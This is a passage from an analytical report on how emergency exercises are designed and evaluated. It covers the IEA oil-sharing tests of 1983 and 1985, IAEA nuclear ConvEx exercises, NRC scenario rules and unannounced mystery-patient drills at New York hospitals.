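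GAO found a contradiction in this. The $98 price depended on other IEA countries saving only 1.7 million barrels a day through regulations and emergency stocks, but the IEA's formula required them to save 2.7 million. If they had saved the full 2.7 million that way, the price would have stayed below $98, and the United States would have used too much oil to meet its own commitment.

The department also kept filling the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock, during the imaginary crisis, which state officials and congressional participants criticized. Two weeks into the test, the department announced a new assumption that most companies with contracts to deliver foreign oil to the reserve had invoked force majeure, a legal term for an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from a contract. Stopping those deliveries cut American imports by 3.7 million metric tons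 over three simulated months. The country's obligation to other members fell by the same amount, from 6.8 million tons to 3.1 million.

Most of this oil came from countries that the scenario had left undisturbed. More than two thirds came from the United Kingdom, an American ally and a fellow member of the IEA. The British government refused to accept that its oil had stopped flowing and left its export figures unchanged.

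American companies then offered far more oil than the country owed.

| American oil in AST-4 | Million metric tons |
|---|---|
| Obligation without the assumed cut in deliveries | 6.8 |
| Obligation used in the test | 3.1 |
| Net voluntary offers, total | 8.1 |
| – from reporting companies | 2.95 |
| – from non-reporting companies | 5.17 |
| Net offers that the IEA matched with a request | 3.9 |

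Reporting companies were the large oil companies that worked with the IEA regularly. All others were non-reporting companies, which for AST-4 included heavy oil users such as car and paper manufacturers. The Energy Department took the result to show that voluntary, market-based measures could deal with a shortage, and said that a fair-sharing program had not been needed.

Many of the offers were not credible. One company made more than two thirds of the offers from non-reporting companies. It offered more oil than the entire American obligation, and more than it had imported into the country in all of 1981. It had not reduced its stocks or supplies to account for the crisis. It also gave so few details that the IEA and its industry experts rejected its offers and created new ones from their own estimates.

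The large oil companies made better offers, but most of these depended on a condition that the government did not meet. Fourteen of the 19 companies made offers. Ten of the 14 had either told the department beforehand that they would need fair sharing or assumed during the test that a program was in place. These ten accounted for 88 percent of the group's net offers, and without them the group would have offered only about 0.35 million tons. The department cited the large companies' offers as evidence against a program, even though most of the companies that made them were counting on one.

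The smaller obligation also affected whether the United States passed. The IEA matched 3.9 million tons, which more than covered an obligation of 3.1 million but would have covered only 57 percent of 6.8 million. The IEA might have looked for more matches if it had needed them, but GAO doubted that it could have found enough among offers of this quality.

AST-4 was still useful, because participants and auditors could see these problems. Ten American states took part, and almost all agreed that the federal government would have to help people cope with prices that high. The test also led other IEA members to question whether the United States would honor its commitments. In February 1984 the United States changed its policy, announcing that it would normally draw heavily on its reserve early in a severe crisis. GAO reported that other members then became more confident in the United States.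 But the criticism also made American officials wary of the next test.

### The 1985 test: fewer decisions to make

The members spent a year and a half designing AST-5, which ran from September to November 1985. American officials first considered repeating or expanding AST-4. GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the Fifth Allocation System Test* (1987) describes how they came to want a much smaller test. In some discussion papers, Energy and State department officials complained that AST-4 had strained relations and become a politicized examination of national policies. In January 1985 an Energy Department official told the IEA that the United States wanted policy issues removed because people had drawn misleading conclusions from AST-4. The United States proposed training staff in the international procedures as the only objective.

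A briefing memorandum for the Deputy Secretary of Energy listed another American objective, which was to "minimize AST-4 controversy that could threaten policies" on the reserve, the free market and a recent agreement about releasing stocks.

In December 1984 the United States proposed rules that would have removed most national decisions from the test. Each country would assume that its consumption had fallen to its supply right, and would not have to explain how. Nobody would draw on stocks or add to them. Surplus oil would go into a common pool, so no country would have an obligation to meet. American officials said they wanted to end the belief that these tests had shown what would happen in the real world. They thought nobody could draw policy conclusions from a plainly artificial exercise.

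All the other governments and most of the companies objected. They said such a mechanical test would discourage companies from taking part and could embarrass governments that had spent money on emergency reserves. Two governments said that under these rules they could not carry out the national tests they had planned. In February 1985 the members reached a compromise that let each country test its own policies or leave most of them out.

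| Element | AST-4 (1983) | AST-5 (1985) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, plus a test of national emergency systems | Mainly training in international procedures |
| Reducing demand | Countries explained their policies | No explanation required |
| Fair sharing | Countries stated their approach | Not mentioned in the test guide |
| Non-reporting companies | Expected to take part directly | Governments could simulate them |
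| Common oil price | None | None |
| Mandatory supply orders | Optional | Optional |
| Supply data | Corrected before the test | Errors left in |
| Agreed deals that fall through | Not included | Included |

The members also dropped a plan to rehearse the decision to act. All the earlier tests had started with the IEA's sharing system already activated. In July 1984 the Secretariat drafted an opening phase in which members would judge how serious the disruption was and decide whether to release stocks together. The United States had suggested the idea but opposed it by late August. State Department planners pointed out that the United States held most government-owned stocks. They feared that other countries would decline to join a simulated release, which would set a bad precedent for a real crisis. They preferred a separate, low-key exercise after more technical work. They were arguing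 for postponement, but this also meant leaving a decision out of the test because the members might fail to agree.

Other changes made the test more realistic. American officials pressed for better data and proposed keeping the starting month secret. The members did not adopt that proposal, but they agreed for the first time to leave errors in the data for participants to find. The IEA also canceled 24 deals after companies and experts had arranged them, which left the experts about two and a half days to find new destinations for 11 million barrels. AST-5 was harder than AST-4 for the people who processed data and matched cargoes, but it was easier for anyone who would have had to defend a national policy.

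### Observers and invented ships

The IEA's rules allowed countries to include regional governments and non-reporting companies, but the United States kept both out of active play. An Energy Department analysis had warned that state participation would add to the planning work and could draw attention to policy conflicts with Washington. California, which had taken part in the two previous tests, wrote in March 1985 to ask for an active role. The department eventually offered the states briefings and weekly reports, and twenty-three states and the District of Columbia signed up as observers. Kansas commented afterwards: "you kept your word; our input was zero." Australia, also a federation, included state and territory officials in its response.

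The non-reporting companies produced about half of America's domestic oil. In September 1984 the department drafted a letter urging them to take part, but never sent it. Officials said there were too many companies to contact, and that choosing only some would be unfair to the rest. GAO calculated that just 28 of them, together with the 17 reporting companies, handled 98 percent of crude oil imports and 90 percent of crude delivered to refineries.

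Government staff made these companies' offers for them, using a file of invented cargoes. Some of the ships took up to six weeks to make a voyage that normally takes 10 to 14 days. The IEA's industry experts could not tell where the ships were, so they could not redirect them until the department explained. Real companies had made faulty offers in 1983, which was a reason to train them, but in 1985 they learned nothing from the government's mistakes.

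The reporting companies did take part, but the rules left them little choice. The department told them not to add to their stocks and to list surplus oil as cargo with no destination yet, from which they would make their voluntary offers. The government had no legal power to stop companies from building up stocks in a real shortage. The industry experts, who had badgered companies for oil in earlier tests, received too much this time and sent back a substantial part of the American oil. The department had estimated that the country would need to divert 1.2 million barrels a day. The country diverted 1.7 million, so the IEA credited it with a right to receive about 0.5 million.

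GAO concluded that these offers were not really voluntary. The Energy Department answered that the American rules also kept companies from trading with one another as they would in a crisis, so the pool stood in for oil that they would have redirected anyway. GAO agreed that the limits on trading were unrealistic, but it did not accept that companies would necessarily have given up all this oil. One benefit of the surplus was that it gave the experts practice with more oil than they would probably handle in an emergency.

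Other countries tested more under the same rules. Fifteen countries simulated systems for allocating scarce oil, West Germany and Sweden simulated rationing, and three used prices. Sweden also issued a simulated mandatory supply order, which no country had done in an earlier test.

Nearly all participants were satisfied with AST-5. Only Italy expressed general dissatisfaction, because the test left out price. The IEA redirected about 195 million barrels over three simulated months, more than in any previous test, and its emergency committee concluded that the system could handle a large disruption effectively and equitably. GAO agreed that AST-5 had gone well within its design and provided useful training. But the committee's conclusion went further than the test supported. AST-5 showed that experts could find destinations for a large volume of oil once governments and companies had supplied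 it, but gave little evidence that American companies would supply it.

### Whether a test can simulate a market

The United States defended the narrower test mainly by arguing that nobody can simulate how a market behaves. In a shortage, prices depend on what millions of frightened people do, and officials in an exercise do not face real prices or losses. The United States also thought the IEA would learn more about national policies from its regular reviews of each country. Energy Department officials added that senior executives, who did not take part in the tests, would decide how much oil a company volunteered in a crisis.

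GAO called this position an oversimplification. It accepted that a test could not fully show whether a market-based policy would work, but noted that researchers regularly study people's reactions in artificial settings such as market surveys and war games. Energy officials replied that a serious study of that kind would take careful preparation, time and money, and that other countries would not want to pay for it. GAO also pointed out that economic models can estimate the damage from a price rise, as the department's own models had in AST-4. And a government can test the mechanics of a policy even if it cannot predict the public's response.

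The argument about mechanics is the strongest of these, because it applied to a known gap. The United States had no fair-sharing program and intended to fall back on mandatory supply orders if companies did not volunteer enough oil. But the Energy Department had no system ready for issuing them. It had not decided how to choose the companies or how to set the amount of oil each would owe. An official at its statistical agency said some methods could be ready in a few days, while others would take up to two months. Energy officials thought this would be soon enough, because they did not expect to need orders in the first two or three months of a crisis, but GAO thought the department might need them sooner.

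The department's lawyers also knew that, under the existing regulations, a company could escape an order by refusing to agree on a price or on a way to settle a price dispute. They gave this as a reason not to send the IEA a detailed description of how orders would work, and they feared that a close look at the orders would lead to an unwelcome discussion of fair sharing. Finding out whether the government could write an enforceable order did not require simulating the psychology of drivers or oil traders.

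The American argument is therefore a good objection to using a test to predict a price or measure how much fuel people will save, but it is a weak reason to leave out the government's own work, such as drafting an order, choosing the companies and deciding when to act.

### What the papers show about motives

There is direct but incomplete evidence that the United States wanted to avoid embarrassment in AST-5. The memorandum to the Deputy Secretary listed reducing controversy as an objective. A State Department official told GAO that the decision to oppose policy reviews was partly a reaction to the criticism of AST-4, and that the United States wanted to perform well and look like a credible partner. The planners also feared that a more realistic test would raise sensitive questions about American policy.

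Several Energy Department officials denied that avoiding controversy was an aim. Other motives certainly played a part. Officials wanted the IEA to rely more on stocks and less on sharing, and they thought another dispute would weaken their case. Oil companies complained about the cost of long tests, and their opposition was the main reason AST-5 did not run for two full cycles. If American officials had only wanted an easy test, they probably would not have pushed for more realistic data.

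In 1983 some IEA officials and observers suspected that the United States had invented the assumed cut in deliveries to its reserve in order to shrink its obligation. The Energy Department said that it needed a quick way to stop filling the reserve, and that its lawyers had warned that canceling completed contracts might require a decision by the President. It also said that the assumption reflected what had happened during the Iranian disruption of 1979. GAO showed that the assumption was questionable and halved the obligation, but this does not prove why officials chose it.

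The American surplus in AST-5 is a similar case. While planning the test, officials worried that a large release from the reserve would give the United States a right to receive oil, and that others would then accuse it of fixing the test. They simulated a large release anyway, and the country did receive such a right. The department knew that its instructions would have this effect if companies followed them, but that does not show that the right was the goal.

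The test could not reveal that the mandatory orders were not ready, whether officials left them out to save money, to protect a policy or to make room for training. But the remedy depends on the motive. More money may be enough if cost is the obstacle, but it won't get a government to rehearse something it does not want others to see.

### From eight weeks to two days

The IEA held two more allocation tests after AST-5 and later replaced them with the ERE, because its members now relied on releasing stocks, as the United States had argued they should in the 1980s. A stock release does not require experts in Paris to find a new destination for each cargo, which was much of the reason the old tests took so long. Part of the old test had become unnecessary, so the reduction from eight weeks to two days is weak evidence of decay.

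The participants still help design the exercise. The IEA told the OECD that a team in its Secretariat writes the scenarios and spends about six months preparing each ERE. The team takes guidance from a design group of the most senior delegates from member countries and the IEA's advisory board of oil companies. An independent expert, typically retired from the oil industry, leads the discussion. A film company produces videos of the imaginary crisis, with IEA staff as the actors.

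This arrangement is useful because senior delegates know what went wrong last time and companies know whether a scenario makes sense. But the same people can steer the scenario away from a decision that their own government or company would find awkward. A stock release involves hard decisions, such as whether a disruption is serious enough to justify one and what to do about a member that contributes less than its share. The published descriptions do not show whether the scenarios include these decisions. Training in how the oil market works is valuable, but AST-5 is a reason not to treat a successful training event as proof that the members would agree.

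### Who decides what is plausible

A scenario can also be too narrow because the plan behind it is too narrow. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japanese experts disagreed about whether a kind of earthquake that causes unusually large tsunamis could occur off the coast of Fukushima. A government research body concluded in 2002 that it could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including places with no record of one. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's final report, describes how the country's disaster planners responded to this warning.

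A panel of experts met 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006 to discuss earthquakes in the region. Its secretariat proposed planning for zones where large earthquakes had occurred before and postponing a decision on zones with no record of them. The final report did not discuss countermeasures for the Fukushima type of tsunami earthquake. Many seismologists would have found this reasonable because they thought earthquakes repeat past patterns, though their estimates for this coast rested on only about four centuries of records.

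The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) is harsher about the nuclear industry and its regulators. It says both had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its electricity, and that the regulator knew the operator had not prepared for this. The commission also blamed the operator, the regulators and the ministry that promoted nuclear power for failing to develop proper evacuation plans for a serious release of radiation.

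These findings are about planning rather than drills, but a drill that follows the official plan has the same limits. Officials cannot practice a sound evacuation plan if nobody has written one, and organizers who take their scenario from an approved list of hazards will not include a tsunami that the list leaves out. An exercise can therefore omit the hard parts without anyone intending to weaken it.

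The host of a ConvEx-3 has much influence over which accident is simulated, because the exercise develops from its own national one. This is practical, since the host knows its own facilities and has to find the responders. The IAEA's minimum conditions on cross-border effects and length rule out a small leak that staff contain within hours. But these conditions set only the scale of the accident, and by themselves they do not require the host to rehearse an embarrassing failure, such as a late warning to a neighboring country.

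The oil tests suggest that designers should not always choose the worst case, because a smaller and more likely crisis can force governments to decide more for themselves. In AST-4 the shortage was so large that the sharing system clearly applied, and the rules set out what each country owed. A shortage of less than 7 percent would have fallen outside those rules, though it could still have done serious economic damage. As GAO noted in 1985, members had agreed only on a process for deciding what to do about a shortage that small, not on any particular action. American law also did not allow the government to order companies to share oil internationally unless the IEA had activated the full system.

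A plausible scenario also makes it harder for participants to excuse a failure by saying that no country could have coped. But someone has to judge what is plausible, and Japan's planners relied on a historical record that was too short. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing a crisis of moderate size, adding a decision that the participants would rather avoid, and using other exercises for events that have never happened. The designer also needs enough independence to keep that decision in the scenario when a powerful participant asks to remove it. In 1985 the other members stopped the United States from making the whole test artificial, but they let it leave out the parts it did not want to rehearse.

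## Scripts, advance notice and tests without warning

A scenario that includes a hard decision can still be easy if the players have known for weeks what was coming, or if the organizers don't let them make the wrong decision.

### How controllers run an exercise

Controllers run the imaginary world while the players respond and the evaluators watch. They work from a timed list of events, which gives each inject's delivery time, recipient and content, and the action that the designers expect to follow. If the players do what the designers expected, the controllers go on to the next item. Otherwise, the controllers can wait, drop a hint or skip ahead.

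An inject can be a telephone call, an instrument reading or an invented news report. Crisis Response Journal's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tests international capabilities* describes an exercise that opened with a "trigger message." Participants then started their procedures by notifying the IAEA of a simulated emergency. Controllers also play the people who are absent. One controller with a telephone may play a reporter, a hospital director and a foreign minister, and in Exercise Crystal, WHO staff stand in for a country's other ministries. These stand-ins keep the exercise moving, but they probably answer faster than a real ministry would.

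A script takes a lot of work because its details have to be consistent. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the scenario that each American nuclear plant writes for its main exercise, and the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2016) lists what inspectors look for. If the reactor core has melted in the scenario, radiation readings inside the plant have to rise. If the power has failed, instruments that depend on it cannot work. Field teams have to find radioactivity where the simulated wind has carried it, and a repair has to take as long as it would with the usual permits, briefings and protective clothing. The NRC also wants responders to "earn" their information where possible. For example, a controller would give a radiation reading only to a technician who has gone to the right place to measure it.

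An exercise can lose its surprise in several ways. If managers know the date, they can put their best people on duty. If they also name the players in advance, those players can reread the plan the night before, while the colleague who would be on shift in a real emergency learns nothing. People who have been through several exercises learn the usual order of events and act before they have evidence. A controller who needs the players to reach the next scripted event may overrule a good decision that would have ended the emergency early. These problems matter little in training, but they make test results look better than they should.

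### ConvEx-3 (2025), an exercise with months of notice

Players in the IAEA's largest exercise knew a great deal beforehand. The agency's registration notice, *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*, gave the dates (24 and 25 June 2025), the host (Romania), the plant (Cernavodă) and the type of event (a severe nuclear emergency). Countries had to register by 8 March, three and a half months ahead. An earlier version, republished by PreventionWeb under the same title, gave the dates as 14 and 15 May, so anyone who had prepared for May had almost six more weeks.

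According to IAEA (2025), the plant's operator and Romania's nuclear regulator developed the exercise, and a committee of international organizations coordinated the international part. Both Romanian bodies would have central roles in a real accident at Cernavodă. An organization that writes a scenario can test its own staff with it only if the writers keep it secret from their colleagues.

The IAEA reported that the 36 hours of play ended at about 17:45 Central European time on 25 June, so they must have started at around six the previous morning. Participants had to decide on simulated evacuations, iodine distribution, medical care, and restrictions on food and trade. An exercise of that length includes a night and at least one shift change, when information easily gets lost. A two-day meeting that breaks for the evening cannot test how well participants pass information from one shift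 to the next.

Participants far from Romania had narrower tasks. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of the OECD, had to survey and report the decisions of governments outside the accident country. The NEA already has this job under a standing plan that international organizations share, so advance notice of the task didn't help it. In Lithuania, the nuclear regulator VATESI followed the accident and drafted messages to the public. VATESI (2025) also describes a parallel exercise in which Lithuanian laboratories analyzed an air filter and other samples supplied by the IAEA. Such a test is fair even if the laboratories have known the date for months, as long as they don't know what the samples contain.

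The IAEA advertised three new elements. Romania's neighbors would have to coordinate measures such as evacuation zones and iodine distribution across borders. The accident would come with threats to the plant's physical protection and computer systems. And the agency would use an expanded social media simulator, which sends press officers a stream of invented posts while they try to inform the public. The simulator itself was not new. The agency had bought a tool of this kind in 2018, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response*, and an IAEA newsletter from June 2020 covered a test of it with Ireland.

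These additions made the exercise harder, but the registration notice had already announced them. The public notices did not include when the release would begin, how large it would be, which way the wind would blow, what form the cyberattack would take or what neighboring governments would decide. Registered participants may have received more detail than the public. An official with only the public information could check telephone numbers and reread procedures, but could not write the answers in advance.

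### Which nuclear exercises come without warning

Countries have to register to take part in a ConvEx-3, so it cannot be a no-notice exercise for them. At least some ConvEx-2 exercises also come with notice. The IAEA reported that Romania both wrote the scenario for the ConvEx-2c of October 2023 and played the country with the accident. In a ConvEx-2b in March 2021, the IAEA had 18 states play the role of requesting help and 29 the role of offering it.

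An outside event can add a surprise that is not in an exercise's script. In *Preparing to Assist in a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency Under all Circumstances* (2020), the IAEA describes a three-day exercise, ConvEx-2b, that it had planned for late March 2020. By then, Covid had sent responders home in many countries and at the IAEA's emergency center. The exercise went ahead with 35 countries, and many players had to work remotely.

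ConvEx-1 is the only level whose purpose depends on surprise. It measures how quickly the contact points respond, and they are supposed to be reachable at any hour. The measurement would mean little if the duty officer knew when the message was coming. The IAEA does not state in its general description of the three levels whether countries are told the day of a check, with only the hour kept secret. A country that knows the day can put a second person on duty, and the check will then show how it performs when it is ready.

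### The case for a script

Safety is the first reason to script an exercise. Organizers cannot improvise with helicopters, fire crews or armed guards at a working power station, so a plant's scenario package has to cover the safety of the plant and the players. Large exercises also need a date set in advance, because no government can keep staff free for an exercise the size of Romania's in 2023 without knowing when it will happen.

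A script also gives everyone something to do. Without one, the reactor crew might repair a pump in the first hour, so that no radiation escapes and the people who came to practice monitoring, evacuation and public information have nothing to respond to. Finally, a fixed script makes results comparable. Two hospitals that receive the same patient with the same story face the same test, whereas in free play one may face an easier test than the other.

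The best-known dispute over these aims concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American war game that combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy side. Early in the game, he used missiles and small boats to sink much of the simulated American fleet. The controllers refloated the ships and later restricted what his forces could do. Van Riper stepped aside and complained publicly that the organizers had scripted an American victory to validate ideas they already favored. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which organized the game, replied that it was an experiment with many new concepts and that nobody was meant to win. Both sides agree that the controllers constrained the play, but they dispute whether that was legitimate. Restarting was a reasonable way to give the live troops their practice, since they were waiting to carry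 out their part on fixed dates. But the first result was still a finding, and nobody could fairly treat a victory after the restart as proof that the concepts worked against an unconstrained opponent.

### Making American nuclear plants vary their scenarios

American nuclear plants hold an evaluated exercise every two years. The NRC inspects the plant's response, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates the local authorities. After many exercises, the plants knew what both agencies expected to see. They worked with state and local officials on scenarios that would demonstrate every important function in a form that was easy to evaluate.

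NRC (2011), the notice of a rule that changed the requirements, describes how predictable the exercises had become. A typical scenario began with a loss of reactor coolant or a ruptured steam generator tube. The accident then moved in order through the four emergency classes, from a "notification of unusual event" up to a General Emergency. Controllers did not let the responders bring the accident under control before radiation escaped. The release began after the plant had declared a General Emergency and stopped before the exercise ended. The NRC considered both this timing and the usual type of containment failure unlikely.

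The NRC feared that these exercises were preconditioning responders for accidents they would probably never face. A crew that has never been allowed to save the reactor in an exercise might give up too early in a real accident, and one used to seeing releases only after a General Emergency is declared might not look for one earlier.

The familiar scenarios also left out attacks, and reviews after September 2001 found problems that the plants had missed as a result. In an attack, some local police officers would have had to both direct traffic for the evacuation and provide an armed response at the plant. Staff might also be unable to reach the emergency rooms on the site. Even a very demanding exercise about a burst pipe might not reveal either problem.

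Some evidence suggests that easy exercises gave a false picture of real performance. A plant has to recognize an emergency and declare the right class, and the NRC considered 15 minutes a reasonable time for this. Between 2000 and 2009, the NRC identified 13 real situations in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all, while reported results for the same task in drills and exercises remained high. A plausible explanation is that players in an exercise expect an emergency, whereas an operator on an ordinary night shift has to decide whether there is one. But the real cases involved only the two lowest classes, and calculating a failure rate would also require the number of declarations that plants made on time. The NRC suggested a different cause, the lack of a time limit in the regulations.

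In June 2006 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to work with the Department of Homeland Security on more varied scenarios, including some with little or no radioactive release. The NRC considered leaving the change to the industry, since every plant had already said it would improve its drills. It chose to write a rule instead because it could not have made the plants keep up a voluntary program. The rule appeared in November 2011, more than five years after the commissioners' instruction.

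Plants now work through a list of required scenarios over an eight-year cycle, which normally includes four exercises, one every two years. The 2016 review procedure addresses most of the old habits.

| Habit in the old exercises | What NRC inspectors look for |
|---|---|
| Responders could not control the accident before a release | Some repairs succeed, and at least one exercise in the cycle includes a repair that prevents or limits serious damage |
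| A large release always came, after a General Emergency | At least one exercise has no release, or one too small for a General Emergency |
| The accident climbed through the classes in order | At least one exercise starts in one of the two highest classes or reaches it within 30 minutes |
| The release stopped before the exercise ended | A release stops only when responders have dealt with its cause |
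| Accidents only | At least one exercise involves an attack |

The procedure also limits repetition between exercises. Of the conditions that trigger an emergency declaration in the new scenario, no more than one may have appeared in the previous exercise or in the practice drills before the new one. The plant cannot use a scenario that it has run as a drill in the past two years. The opening situation should not contain obvious clues about what will fail. Inspectors send their comments at least 30 days before the exercise, and the NRC keeps the scenario out of its public files until the exercise is over. Once in each cycle, staff must be able to fill their posts between 6 p.m. and 4 a.m.

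The exercises remain partly predictable. Each cycle has four exercises and a known list of things to cover, so an attentive employee can work out what the last one still has to cover. A plant can practice an attack scenario and then use the same staff in the evaluated exercise, as long as details such as the direction of the attack and the number of attackers change. The NRC accepts that some of these staff will guess an attack is coming. The rules also set no interval between attack exercises. A plant could hold one at the start of a cycle and the next at the end of the following cycle, 14 years later, and the procedure says only that the NRC expects plants not to do this.

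No list of scenarios can make an exercise fully realistic. According to the procedure, an exercise has to demonstrate so many functions that the scenario will probably not match the responders' real actions completely. The plant still writes the scenario and controls the exercise, and the inspector reviews the scenario's credibility in an estimated 12 to 16 hours. But the rule does remove the most harmful piece of advance knowledge, which was that the accident would always end the same way.

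### Mystery patients in New York

The NRC changed the content of its exercises, but the dates were known in advance. New York City's health department used a simple script and gave hospital staff no warning. Between December 2015 and May 2016, it sent actors feigning symptoms of a dangerous infection into hospital emergency departments. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports the results of 95 of these "mystery patient" drills.

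The department invited 50 hospitals, and 49 agreed. In 42 drills the actor posed as a patient with a recent fever and a respiratory illness after a trip to the Middle East, which suggested Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS). In the other 53 the actor claimed to have been to Europe and wore a painted rash that suggested measles. The actor also served as the controller. An evaluator came in separately with a hospital employee, one of at most two there who knew about the drill, and timed the staff's response. The hospital passed if staff gave the patient a mask and isolated the patient from others. It failed if nobody had assessed the patient within 30 minutes. The actor ended the drill after a clinician's first examination, and everyone involved then discussed it.

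| Result | All 95 drills |
|---|---|
| Passed (mask and isolation) | 74 (78%) |
| Patient received a mask | 84 (88%) |
| Staff asked about recent travel | 81 (85%) |
| Median time from entry to mask | 1.5 minutes (longest 47) |
| Median time from entry to isolation | 8.5 minutes (longest 57) |

The median times were good, but the slowest cases were far worse, and a contagious patient who spends 47 minutes in a waiting room without a mask can infect many people. Only 36 percent of staff cleaned their hands, and in the drills that led to isolation, staff wore the recommended protective equipment 74 percent of the time. They would probably have remembered these basic precautions more often if they had known that an evaluator was watching.

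Asking about travel made the largest difference. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 88 percent of the drills in which they asked about travel, and in 21 percent of those in which they did not. Foote and colleagues infer that asking routinely could prevent exposures, which is plausible because the answer was the main clue in the script. But nobody randomly assigned staff to ask, and a careful nurse may be more likely both to ask and to fetch a mask.

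Nineteen hospitals failed at least one drill, and there were 21 failures in total, so at most two hospitals failed more than once. A single drill is therefore weak evidence about a particular hospital, although the 95 drills together give a fair picture of the city. The researchers did not measure how crowded or short-staffed the departments were. An actor cannot produce a fever on demand, and some staff may have noticed that the rash was painted on.

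The standard for passing a no-notice drill matters as much as the lack of warning. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports 50 similar drills at 41 community health centers in the city. The centers passed 49 of them, but they could pass by either giving the patient a mask or referring the patient to the medical team. When nearly everyone passes a no-notice exercise, the reason may be excellent staff or an easy standard.

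### What happened when the story changed

A later round of drills tested whether staff could handle a patient who did not fit the familiar pattern. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 drills between January and June 2026 at emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centers in New York, New Jersey and the U.S. Virgin Islands. The actor played a patient who had a cough, a pink eye and a fever that had started overnight, but had not traveled. When staff asked about contact with anyone ill, the actor replied, "Does a sick bird count?" In the scenario, the patient had tried to rescue a dying duck in Central Park without gloves and might have caught avian influenza.

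Staff asked about symptoms in 93 percent of the drills and about travel in 80 percent, but at the first assessment they asked about sick birds or other animals in only 10 percent. They masked and isolated the patient in 60 percent. The actors were instructed to tell the clinician about the duck even if nobody asked, yet staff recognized the risk of avian influenza in only 45 of the 71 drills with a recorded answer.

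The drop from 78 to 60 percent does not prove that hospitals got worse, because the disease, the region and the types of clinic were all different. Emergency departments alone managed 23 of 42, or 55 percent, so the clinics did not pull the result down. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that screening routines designed for travelers' diseases had not adapted to an infection people can catch at home. Winter flu may also have made an ordinary explanation seem more likely. If they are right about the routines, this is the kind of preconditioning the NRC worried about, and surprise alone would not have fixed it. Another unannounced round with a patient back from the Middle East would have missed the gap.

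The drills were also not completely secret. Once a drill was scheduled, the facility's coordinator received a one-page handout on avian influenza, and the organizers encouraged facilities to train their staff. The researchers acknowledge that some staff may have found out about the drill. Neither this study nor the 2017 one ran announced drills for comparison, so it remains unknown how much surprise affected the results.

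A hospital can cope with this kind of test because it involves one actor, takes a couple of hours and alarms nobody outside the building. False news of a reactor accident, sent to 75 governments without warning, could start a real evacuation. An international no-notice exercise would have to mark every message as an exercise, which the New York actors did not do, and it would work best for the first steps of a response. It could test whether the duty officer answers at night and can find someone with the authority to act, and whether that person can join a call within the hour. As in New York, each organization could agree to the program in advance and tell only one or two trusted employees the date.

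## Who evaluates the exercise and who sees the results

Suppose a duty officer misses the first alert in an exercise and an observer writes this down. The note is useful only if it reaches someone who can change the duty roster. Before it does, one person decides how serious the failure was, and another decides who may read about it. The three regimes handle these decisions differently.

### Oil: a committee reviews its own exercise

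The IEA shares the findings of an exercise with only a small group. Delegates to the Standing Group on Emergency Questions, the member governments' committee on oil emergencies, agree on the broad objectives before each ERE. Afterwards, all participants fill in a survey. The Secretariat, which wrote the scenarios, reviews the exercise and reports its review and the survey results to the committee. The committee reaches its conclusions in confidential meetings, and the designers take them into account when they plan the next exercise.

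The questionnaire for the OECD's compendium asked the IEA which indicators it used, what the evaluation had concluded and whether it could attach the documents. The IEA called the evaluation internal and described the survey, but mentioned no other measure and gave no conclusions.

A survey can show whether delegates found the session useful, but it is a poor way to discover that several governments overestimate how fast they can release oil, because their delegates may share the mistake. The email half of the exercise could produce better evidence, since the Secretariat can see which governments sent their data, when they sent it and how many errors it contained. The committee may well receive a one-page table of those results, but outsiders cannot know whether it does.

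### Nuclear accidents: what the IAEA restricts and what it publishes

The IAEA posts some of its exercise results on USIE, a secure website that governments' official contact points use to exchange emergency messages. For the ConvEx-2b exercise of March 2020, it announced that it would post the results and its own evaluation there so that all member states and international organizations could learn from them. Governments that did not take part in the exercise can read this material, but the public cannot.

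The agency has been more open about some of its largest exercises. Full reports on two of them are on its public website, although their covers are marked "limited distribution." After the 2005 exercise, officials from the national authorities responsible under the two conventions discussed a draft report and recommended that the IAEA publish it. The final version appeared in August, three months after the exercise. For the 2013 exercise, each participant's chief evaluator was to report in December, the IAEA was to draft the joint report in January, and a working group of international organizations and the host was to discuss it in February. A senior IAEA official told that group that the agency would also inform its Board of Governors.

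Most of the judgments in these reports come from the participants. IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) describes how each evaluator graded the common objectives as excellent, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For each deficiency, the evaluator also recorded whether it was critical, major or minor, and whether planning, training or resources had caused it. Participants could decide which objectives applied to them.

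| | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries taking part, including the host | 62 | 59 |
| Countries that graded their performance | 8 | 11 |
| International organizations that did so | 6 | 6 |
| Common objectives | 5 | 6 |
| "Unsatisfactory" grades on these objectives | 6 | 5 |

Most participating countries therefore have no public grade. Some had done little more than confirm messages, so they had little to assess. But in 2013 the IAEA expected every country that participated at the fuller level to submit an evaluation, and ten of those countries, including the United States, are not listed among those that submitted one.

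The people who evaluated the exercise had often run it too. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2005) Exercise Report* (2005) lists the same IAEA official as lead controller and lead evaluator of the international part. Seven of the eight international organizations used one person as both chief controller and chief evaluator, as did four of the seven countries listed. The IAEA used two people for its own part. Combining the roles saves money in a small office, and the controller knows best what the players should have done. But a controller who gave players a confusing message will be reluctant to blame the message for their failure.

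The grades are also hard to compare. In 2005 the European Commission gave itself "unsatisfactory" for coordinating information to the media. Its team could not reach the responsible service at the IAEA. The IAEA graded itself "satisfactory" on the same objective. In 2013 five international organizations graded how well they had all worked together. Two chose "excellent," two "satisfactory" and one, the International Civil Aviation Organization, "unsatisfactory." They may have seen different parts of the response or had different standards.

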